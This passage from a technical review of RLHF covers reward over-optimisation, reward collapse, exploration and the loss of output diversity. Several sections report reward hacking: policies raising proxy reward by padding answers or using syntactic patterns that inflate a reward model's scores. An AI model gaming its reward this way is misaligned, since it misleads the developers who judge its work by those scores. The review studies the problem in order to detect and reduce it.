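| KL divergence | 4 | 16 | 55 | 100 | 225 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0 |

The policy achieves more than 60% of the possible gain by a divergence of 4, and stays within 13% of the maximum gain between 16 and 100. The curve is flat near its peak, but the position of the peak is sensitive to the constants. Lowering $b$ from 0.1 to 0.09 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 106 and raises it by a quarter. In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy models grew, while $a$ hardly changed for PPO. A stopping point that suits one reward model can therefore be much too early or too late for another.

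Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind the curve. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. With as much noise as signal, that is half a point. This kind of error makes optimisation less effective, but the gold reward would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true.

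The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at the start of optimisation, so it can't hold there.

Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty did not measurably change the gold reward at a given divergence. It only changed where the run ended, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the hyperparameters. The result is compatible with the stability that Zheng and colleagues got from the penalty, since a penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is reliable without improving the reward model.

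Because the gold model is correct by definition, their design also leaves out the errors human raters sometimes make when they choose a response that only looks better.

### How much preference data helps

More comparisons improved the proxies, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed.

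This formula follows from two limits. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within a divergence $K$ of a reference policy whose responses are chosen independently of reward can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average.

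Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and the peak gold reward followed this curve closely. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. But $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so part of the gain may come from the wider range of prompts.

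If the formula is right, the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons. This number can't be used directly as a KL target for PPO, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from the original policy, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, although it has no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate similarly at higher KL divergences, even before the first pass through the data ends.

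### Reward collapse

Reward collapse, in which every prompt gets the same distribution of scores, comes from the loss that trains the reward model. Suppose raters rank $n$ responses to each prompt, and the reward model may give scores between 0 and 1. If training continues until the model fits the rankings as well as possible, the scores $r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_n$ for a prompt are those that maximise

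$$\sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j),$$

where $U$ rewards the model for separating a better response from a worse one. In the Bradley-Terry loss, $U(z) = \log\sigma(z)$. The prompt appears nowhere in this sum, so it can't affect the scores.

The choice of $U$ affects the scores, but no single choice suits both a prompt for a short story and a prompt for a sum. For four responses, $U(z) = -1/z$ gives scores of about 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0, a reasonable spread for four short stories. $U(z) = z$ gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which suits four answers to a sum, two right and two wrong.

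Reward collapse can also reduce diversity. Suppose the reference model gives each of the four answers to the sum 25% of the time, and the two right answers differ only in wording. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the two right answers equally often. With the evenly spread scores, it gives the top-ranked answer 96% of the time.

The prompt-aware remedy chooses $U$ according to the prompt, using one function to push scores to the extremes for closed questions and another to spread them out for open-ended requests. The researchers who proposed it in 2023 proved that the score distributions then differ between prompts, and the collapse was much milder in their experiments. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which prompts are open-ended.

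*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes reward models in which the score gap between two responses depends too much on the responses and too little on the prompt. These models generalize poorly to new prompt-response pairs, even when the prompts appeared in training.

The theory of reward collapse describes a reward model trained until it fits its training data perfectly, but developers may stop well before that. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) got their best reward model from a single pass through 82,000 comparisons.

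### Larger reward models and familiar prompts

Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, used RLHF as the first of several reinforcement learning stages for reasoning models. They trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its score on the chat test Arena-Hard was much lower after a correction for style. Response length was far more stable with the largest reward model. The two reward models had similar scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test (92.0 and 95.2).

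Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made runs unstable or caused training to collapse. The group therefore took its RLHF prompts from the preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including mathematics lowered accuracy on a maths competition benchmark by 2%.

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the group had to work to keep runs going. All three versions below used $\beta = 0.001$, and the figures are for the best model before each run collapsed:

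| Method | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging within each response first stops long responses from dominating the update. To bound the rewards, the team subtracted the group average, divided by the standard deviation and applied a tanh function, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Bounding the rewards extended useful training by 400 steps. It raised the ordinary score but slightly lowered the style-corrected score, so the extra training seems to have improved style more than substance.

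None of these measures was necessary with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy. Training with no KL penalty and unbounded rewards scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 90.0 with all the measures in place. Some of the apparent sensitivity to PPO's or GRPO's settings may therefore be due to a weak reward model.

Although the RLHF run was stable, it made the 8-billion-parameter reasoning-only model worse at following explicit instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 66.3 to 45.5, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9. The researchers partly attribute the drop to the reward model favouring qualities that conflict with strict constraints. A later training stage with checkable instructions raised the IFEval score above its starting level.

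### Reward hacking and falling entropy in the same runs

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tracked both reward hacking and response entropy in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used PPO to train models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Adding 5 million prompts to the original 1 million did not improve results. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, while entropy fell throughout training.

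For most tasks, a generative reward model compared each response with a reference answer, either a known solution or the best of several SFT responses. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean the policy had beaten the reference. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained syntactic patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

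They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and trained on code and mathematics first. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% made the results worse.

How long scores kept improving depended on the source of the reward. Scores on tasks with automatic checks, such as running the code, improved for the whole run. Scores on tasks graded by a reward model improved until about step 2,800 when the model had the correct answer to compare against, and until about step 2,100 when it did not.

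Compared with ordinary training, the new recipe produced higher entropy in creative writing and role-play but lower entropy in mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, where the rewards were the most reliable and performance also improved. Falling entropy alone is therefore not a sign of reward hacking. Shen and colleagues suspect that a reward model with no correct answer to compare against detects only large differences between responses, and that a policy trained on such differences loses variety quickly. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause because it changed both the selection and the order of prompts.

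### Retraining the reward model on the policy's output

An obvious fix is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ such rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. With the illustrative constants above, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 7.4$ from 0.74 to 1.76. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

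*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* points out that the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns, but PPO and similar algorithms treat the reward model as fixed. This results in a loop the paper calls "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors.

Retraining might be expected to correct such errors. In a simplified setting, if a response has true value $U$ and the reward model gives it $r$, one training step of size $\eta$ on that response changes its score by about

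$$-\eta\,(r - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters. An overrated response loses score. But a model too small to represent people's preferences may be able to fix one error only by creating another, and in the paper's small simulations collapse was particularly likely with such models.

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the expected change in score to the reward, so the policy avoids responses that would score lower after the reward model is retrained. Since $U$ is unknown in practice, a second variant estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two versions.

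The paper tests both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model standing in for human raters. A judge compared each version's answers with those of ordinary iterative RLHF on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The judge preferred the version with access to the stand-in's preferences 440 times and ordinary RLHF 256 times. The practical version won more narrowly, 242 to 201 with 374 ties. Only the reward model's last layer was trainable, which limits its capacity and may make the problem worse than it would be with a fully trained reward model. The comparisons measure the quality of the answers, not their variety.

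### Telling reward errors from loss of diversity under a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues point out that a policy can also collapse when the reward is perfect. In the example with the paragraph about the cat, with correct rewards and $\beta = 0.25$, the policy would answer "Felix" 96% of the time. With the faulty reward model, it writes the paragraph 99.8% of the time. Both policies have very low entropy, but the first has a true average reward of 1.96 and the second has one of almost zero.

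The most useful check is therefore a measure of quality that was not used in training. If it falls while the reward rises or holds steady, the reward is wrong. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward, which gave credit for partly correct answers, stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. That run had no learned reward model, but the same check works with one. If quality improves while variety falls, reward errors are a less likely explanation for the lost variety, although they can narrow a policy at the same time as another cause.

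Padding or a stock phrase that recurs across responses and raises the score of bad answers also suggests that the reward model is at fault. Replacing the reward model with a more accurate one is a stronger test, because any narrowing that persists needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues stopped the growth in response length by using a larger reward model, but they did not report whether it also preserved variety.

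In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train one policy on a gold reward model and another on a proxy, stop both at the same KL divergence, and compare the variety of their responses. Any extra loss of variety under the proxy would then be due to the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues had suitable gold models, but they compared rewards, not variety.

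## Gaps in the preference data and lack of exploration

A reward model makes its worst mistakes on responses unlike any that people compared, so Xiong and colleagues trace over-optimisation to the preference data. They argue that offline PPO and offline DPO, which get no new human comparisons once training starts, are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the data cover every prompt and every possible response. No dataset comes close to that coverage, so they propose distrusting the reward where comparisons are scarce and collecting new comparisons to fill the gaps.

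### A good answer that nobody compared

Suppose people like "Biscuit" best, and the true rewards are 1 for "Luna", 2 for "Felix" and 3 for "Biscuit". With $\beta = 1$ and the usual reference model, the optimal policy answers "Biscuit" 34% of the time. But if the raters compared only "Luna" and "Felix", their choices determine the difference between those two rewards and leave the reward for "Biscuit" undetermined. If the reward model assigns "Biscuit" a reward of 0, the trained policy gives that answer 2.5% of the time, and if it assigns 6, 91% of the time. More comparisons of "Luna" with "Felix" would not help determine the reward for "Biscuit".

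DPO has the same problem, and even unlimited comparisons would not solve it if some responses never appeared. Xiong and colleagues show that DPO is sure to find $\pi^*$ only if the distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ that produced the compared responses satisfies

$$\sup_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)} < \infty$$

for every prompt. If "Biscuit" can never appear in the data, this ratio is infinite.

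A finite ratio can be almost as bad, because real datasets are finite. If the data source produces "Biscuit" once in 10,000 responses, 5,000 comparisons will contain it about once. Xiong and colleagues cite PPO runs at Anthropic that reached a KL divergence of more than 25 from the initial model. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the policy is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times as probable as it was under the initial model. A dataset sampled from the initial model would almost certainly not contain it.

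### RLHF as a bandit problem

Xiong and colleagues treat RLHF as a contextual bandit problem to work out how much data is enough. In such a problem, the learner sees a context, picks one action and gets feedback on that action alone. In RLHF, the context is the prompt, the action is a whole response, and the feedback is a comparison between two responses.

In standard bandit theory, the goal is to find the action with the highest reward, so the optimal policy is deterministic. Xiong and colleagues instead use the KL-penalised objective, whose optimal policy is stochastic, because a language model should also give varied responses and stay faithful to its earlier training.

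They illustrate the penalty's effect with points on a plane. The reference distribution is a mixture of several Gaussian clusters, and the reward is a point's horizontal position, so people "prefer" points further to the right. As $\beta$ falls, the optimal distribution moves right and loses the structure of the original.

The effect is easy to calculate for two equally common, round clusters with a variance of 1 and centres 2 units apart horizontally. Both clusters move right by $1/\beta$ and keep their shape, but the right-hand one becomes $e^{2/\beta}$ times as common as the other. At $\beta = 1$ it has 88% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ the left-hand cluster has almost no probability, and the right-hand one has moved 10 units, far from the original data. The reward is correct and the optimum is exact in this example, so gaps in the data do not cause the loss of the left-hand cluster.

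### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Xiong and colleagues' guarantees depend on three main assumptions: the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the optimiser returns the exact optimum for any reward. The first assumption makes coverage much easier to achieve, because the data only has to cover the relevant combinations of features, not every possible text.

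When no new comparisons are available, they recommend pessimism, which means subtracting a measure of uncertainty from the learned reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,\Gamma(x,y), \qquad \Gamma(x,y) = \lVert \phi(x,y) - \nu \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features, $\nu$ is a reference point such as the initial model's average features, and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features differed within each compared pair. $\Gamma$ is large when a response differs from the reference point in ways that few comparisons tested.

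If the reward model estimates a reward of 6 for "Biscuit" and a pessimistic correction of 5 points lowers it to 1, the policy answers "Biscuit" 7% of the time instead of 91%. This rate is safer but well below the optimal 34%. Pessimism protects against overrated responses, but it can't show that an unfamiliar response is good.

With high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to the uncertainty about that policy's responses. The data must therefore cover the responses of a good policy, but need not cover every bad response. A variant penalises the policy's average uncertainty as a whole. If it uses the initial model as the reference point, the resulting policy is, with high probability, no worse than that model, however poor the data.

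For DPO, pessimism adds the margin $c\,[\Gamma(x,y_w) - \Gamma(x,y_l)]$ to the difference between the two log-ratios in each pair's loss. If the winner is the less familiar response, the margin is positive, and the loss pushes the policy less strongly to raise the winner's probability.

Real reward models are neural networks, and $\Gamma$ has no known exact formula for them. A common substitute is to train five reward models, average their scores and subtract a multiple of the variance. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation, but their own experiments don't test pessimism.

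### Pairing the main policy with an explorer

If people can label new responses during training, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. In each round, the main policy is the optimum for the current reward estimate. A second policy, the "enhancer", generates responses to compare with the main policy's. It is chosen to maximize the uncertainty about its responses' reward relative to the main policy's, but its KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by $\beta$, may not exceed that uncertainty. The enhancer's responses can be mediocre because only the main policy has to be good in the end.

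With this pairing, the initial dataset needs no particular coverage. To bring at least one round's main policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the method needs a number of comparisons on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ depends on how large the reward weights can be and is at most 1/4. A reward with 3,000 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would require more than 14 billion comparisons, before any constant factors. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning a dataset.

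A simpler version replaces the enhancer with the initial model. Its guarantee holds only if the existing dataset covers the difference between the optimal policy and the initial model reasonably well and is about as large as the new dataset. Meta's Llama 2 project met the size requirement, with 1.5 million existing comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

In practice, developers replace the enhancer with rougher methods. Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Developers can also generate $n$ responses with the main policy and keep the one with the highest reward. This limits the KL divergence from the main policy to $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.2 for eight responses. But the responses with the highest rewards are not necessarily those whose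 reward estimates are most uncertain.

### Iterative DPO and rejection sampling in steps

Iterative DPO is a practical version of the online method. The current policy and its partner policy generate responses, a person or a stronger reward model labels them, and DPO trains on all the comparisons collected so far. Some versions use the previous round's policy as the new reference model. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference model, so the KL penalty always applies to the policy's total divergence from it.

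Their other method requires no new human labels. It builds on RSO, an earlier technique that trains a reward model on the existing comparisons and uses it to select and label new responses for DPO. RSO tries to draw these responses from the optimal policy by rejection sampling. It generates responses with the initial model and accepts each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$. If a typical response scores 1 point below the best and $\beta = 0.1$, its acceptance probability is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000.

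The multi-step version approaches the target through intermediate policies with gradually smaller $\beta$. With 11 suitably spaced steps in this example, each would accept about 40% of the candidates. The experiments used three steps, with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

### What the experiments tested

Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and also to score the results. Offline DPO used about 77,000 comparisons. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of them and added 52,000 new ones over two further rounds, with the initial model as the second policy. The last column counts a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5 over 100 prompts.

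| Method | Gold reward, familiar prompts | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4's score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

Each round of iterative DPO achieved a higher reward than the last at the same KL divergence, as theory predicts. But multi-step RSO achieved 85% of iterative DPO's improvement over offline DPO on familiar prompts, and 93% on unfamiliar ones, without new preference labels. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on fresh responses, and a reward model trained on the existing comparisons was good enough to label them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that rewards are simpler to learn than policies and so generalise better from the same data. They still prefer new human feedback, because a reward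 model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the data it was trained on.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deliberate exploration, because iterative DPO used the initial model as the partner, and no run used an enhancer that searched for uncertainty.

The improvements held at all four sampling temperatures tested, from 0.2 to 1. Rewards were generally highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at the other settings. This variation rules out the most extreme form of distributional collapse, because a policy that always gave the same response would earn the same rewards at any temperature.

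Longer responses may account for part of the later gains. The average response length under iterative DPO rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Responses averaged 241 under offline DPO and 240 under multi-step RSO, so length can't explain why multi-step RSO did better than offline DPO.

In a larger test, the group started from Zephyr-SFT-7B and used the best of eight responses for exploration. After three rounds, the model won 30.49% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, or 24.17% after correcting for length. The study's headline result, a length-controlled win rate of 34.79%, came from a further run with a stronger reward model, heavily filtered prompts and extra prompts written by GPT-4, so the additional 10.6 points can't be credited to iterative DPO alone.

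The study describes PPO as unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters, but it trains no model with PPO and instead cites earlier work, including the study by Engstrom and colleagues. It does report a practical difficulty with DPO, since the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the best by gold reward. The best checkpoint could appear after two or three passes through the data. The researchers used the gold reward to choose when to stop training, which made DPO a stronger baseline than most developers could obtain.

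Although the argument for the KL penalty starts from the need for diverse outputs, Xiong and colleagues never measure diversity. They report rewards, KL divergences, win rates and response lengths. Their experiments therefore support the claim that fresh data improve the policy, but do not show whether fresh data make its responses more varied.

### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

Later theory has weakened the case for an enhancer. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares one response from the current optimal policy with one from the reference model. Xiong and colleagues required good existing data for this pairing, but Wu and colleagues prove that it works without such data or any bonus for uncertainty. The total shortfall from the optimum over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

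With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it is under the reference model. Any response that is likely under the optimal policy will therefore eventually appear in ordinary sampling from the reference model.

The delay can be very long when $\beta$ is small, because the maximum ratio rises from 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ to about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for general preferences, which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, contains the same factor.

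*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee for sampling without an exploration bonus that does not depend on the eluder dimension, a measure of how hard a set of possible reward functions is to explore. In exchange, when the learner sees rewards directly, the bound includes a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. Plain sampling has the better bound when the KL penalty is strong, and deliberate exploration has the better one when it is weak. These bounds are upper limits on the shortfall, so plain sampling may do much better than its bound.

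Other researchers still build exploration into their algorithms. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends exploration to penalties other than KL divergence, adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward and comparing responses from the current and previous policies. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) also bases its exploration policy on an uncertainty bonus, while protecting the privacy of the raters' labels.

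Plain sampling explores only while the policy remains random. If training has made nearly all the policy's responses alike, the next round of comparisons will contain little new information, so a loss of diversity can also cause gaps in the data.

### Rewarding novelty during RLHF

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for writing text that is hard to predict. A small network tries to predict the language model's internal representation of the text once the next token is added. Its prediction error becomes a bonus for that token, unless the token was the policy's most probable choice. As the network learns, the bonus for familiar continuations shrinks. The total reward combines this bonus with the reward model's score and the KL penalty.

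Xiong and colleagues' enhancer looks for responses whose reward is uncertain. This method instead keeps the reward model fixed and collects no new preferences, so it can make the output more varied but cannot fill gaps in the data.

Sun and colleagues trained four models with PPO to summarise Reddit posts and sampled ten summaries for each of 2,000 posts. They measured variety of wording by the share of word sequences that were distinct and similarity of meaning by comparing numerical representations of the summaries. The last two columns show how much of the diversity lost between SFT and ordinary RLHF the bonus restored.

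| Model | Distinct sequences, SFT | Ordinary RLHF | With curiosity | Wording restored | Meaning restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 36% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 51% | 11% |

The bonus restored more variety in wording than in meaning in every model, and very little of either in Gemma-7B. The reward model's scores stayed the same or rose slightly. MT-Bench is a better check because the models were trained on the reward model's scores. GPT-4 graded versions trained to follow instructions on this benchmark, and all four scored 0.10 to 0.47 points higher out of 10 with the bonus.

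Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 made Gemma-2B's output more varied but lowered its reward, with or without the bonus. At either setting, the bonus increased variety without lowering the reward. Giving it for every token, instead of only the roughly 20% that were not the most probable choice, did not increase variety further and reduced the reward from 0.95 to 0.88. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between quality and diversity persists, and that their models are generally less varied than the SFT models.

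### Lost diversity spreads between questions

During training on mathematics, a model's answers can become less varied even on questions it has never answered correctly. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the answers that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gave during GRPO training with the same number of answers from the original models. The models in training solved questions faster at first, but the original models eventually solved more of the training questions. On questions still unsolved, the models in training had also produced fewer distinct answers.

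This is surprising because GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the model's answers to it are wrong. If questions did not affect one another, the model would still answer unsolved ones as it did before training. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions. The same weights produce the answers to every question, so an update that concentrates probability on one question's correct answer can also narrow the answers to others.

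They tested two kinds of bonus. Historical exploration favours answers that the model has seldom given to a question during training, with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an answer it has given $N$ times. On its own, this bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. It worked better after the researchers subtracted a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, for example, the bonus is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative after it. Batch exploration penalises answers that occur more than once among the current samples.

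| Method | Distinct answers among 8, solved questions | Distinct answers among 8, unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Historical exploration | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Batch exploration | 2.28 | 5.39 |

Historical exploration solved more training questions than batch exploration but left the variety within a set of eight answers almost unchanged. A model could earn the historical bonus by giving eight copies of one rare answer, then switching to another rare answer next time. Exploring widely during training therefore doesn't guarantee a varied model at the end. In Xiong and colleagues' method, too, exploration helps the policy find the optimum, but $\beta$ and the reference model determine how varied that optimum is.

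Song and colleagues could count distinct answers because a program can recognise when two mathematical answers are equivalent, and the original models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Responses to open-ended requests are much harder to count, and the study did not test training on human preferences. That training also uses one set of weights for every prompt, so a loss of variety could plausibly spread from some prompts to others there too. A policy that has settled into one style on common prompts might then give raters less varied responses to compare on rare ones.

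## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

In the most detailed measurement so far, two fully trained models kept only 34% and 38% of the semantic diversity of their shared base model. One of them had already lost 62% of that diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, although such losses are usually attributed to RLHF. Earlier studies disagree about which stage reduces diversity most, partly because they measured different things.

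### Measuring variety

The simplest diversity measures count distinct word sequences. Suppose a model suggests a cat's name three times, writing "Call her Luna", "How about Luna" and "Call her Felix". Six of the nine words are distinct, as are five of the six two-word sequences. By this standard, the first and third responses are the most alike because they share two words, even though they suggest different names.

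Embedding distance is meant to compare the meanings of responses. A network turns each response into a list of numbers, and the distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. If the numbers depended only on the name, the two "Luna" responses would have a similarity of 1, and each would have a similarity of 0 with "Felix". The average distance over the three pairs would be 0.67.

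The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. Put the similarities between all $n$ responses in a matrix, divide it by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

In the example the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.9. The score ranges from 1 for identical responses to $n$ for $n$ completely unrelated ones. It measures similarity rather than counting ideas, so sixteen responses with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair would also score 1.9, even if each contained a different idea.

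Token entropy is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, so it doesn't require comparing responses. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) averages it over a response and takes the exponential to get a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. If the cat-naming policy writes "Call her" with certainty and then picks a name with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its entropy is zero for the first two tokens and 0.90 for the name. The average is 0.30, so the branching factor is $e^{0.30}$, or about 1.35. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on that work, describes alignment training as concentrating probability sharply in the early part of a response.

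High token entropy doesn't guarantee varied content. A model that answered "Call her Luna" half the time and "How about Luna" the other half would be unpredictable at the first token but would always suggest the same name.

Measured diversity also depends on whether the responses answer the same prompt. A model that always names cats "Luna" and dogs "Rex" has no variety per prompt but some across prompts. Only comparing answers to different prompts reveals the opposite problem, in which a model uses the same tone or stock phrase for every subject.

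### The model that liked 97

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models came from an essay about a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, a model without fine-tuning. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability. To the question "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%.

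Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. A higher temperature makes both sensible and absurd alternatives more probable, and the most likely answer was so much more probable than the rest that the absurd alternatives became common before the sensible ones did.

The essay originally blamed RLHF. Janus later added a correction, after several sources said OpenAI had used another method for this model. According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, that method was supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

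The reply shows that a model can collapse without RLHF, but it is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. It covers few prompts, and a later note in it cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which showed lower-entropy predictions after RLHF. One commenter also objected that token entropy may stay high even when every story ends in a wedding party, as had happened with one over-optimised model, because stories can reach that ending in many ways. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more uniform than its predecessor's.

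### The first controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-$n$ sampling on summarising Reddit posts. They trained LLaMA-7B, using PPO with $\beta = 0.05$ for RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured diversity by the length-corrected number of distinct word sequences, the embedding distance between summaries, and how often one summary contradicted or implied another.

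Summaries of the same post were much less varied after RLHF than after SFT, both in wording and in meaning. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference. The researchers then repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, in five sizes. These are the average embedding distances:

| Model size | One post, SFT | One post, RLHF | Across posts, SFT | Across posts, RLHF | Across posts, best-of-$n$ |
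|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 350M | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2.7B | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6.7B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In the largest model, RLHF removed 87% of the variety among summaries of the same post but none of the variety between summaries of different posts. Because the posts differ, a policy can produce one predictable summary for each and still look varied to anyone who reads only one summary per post.

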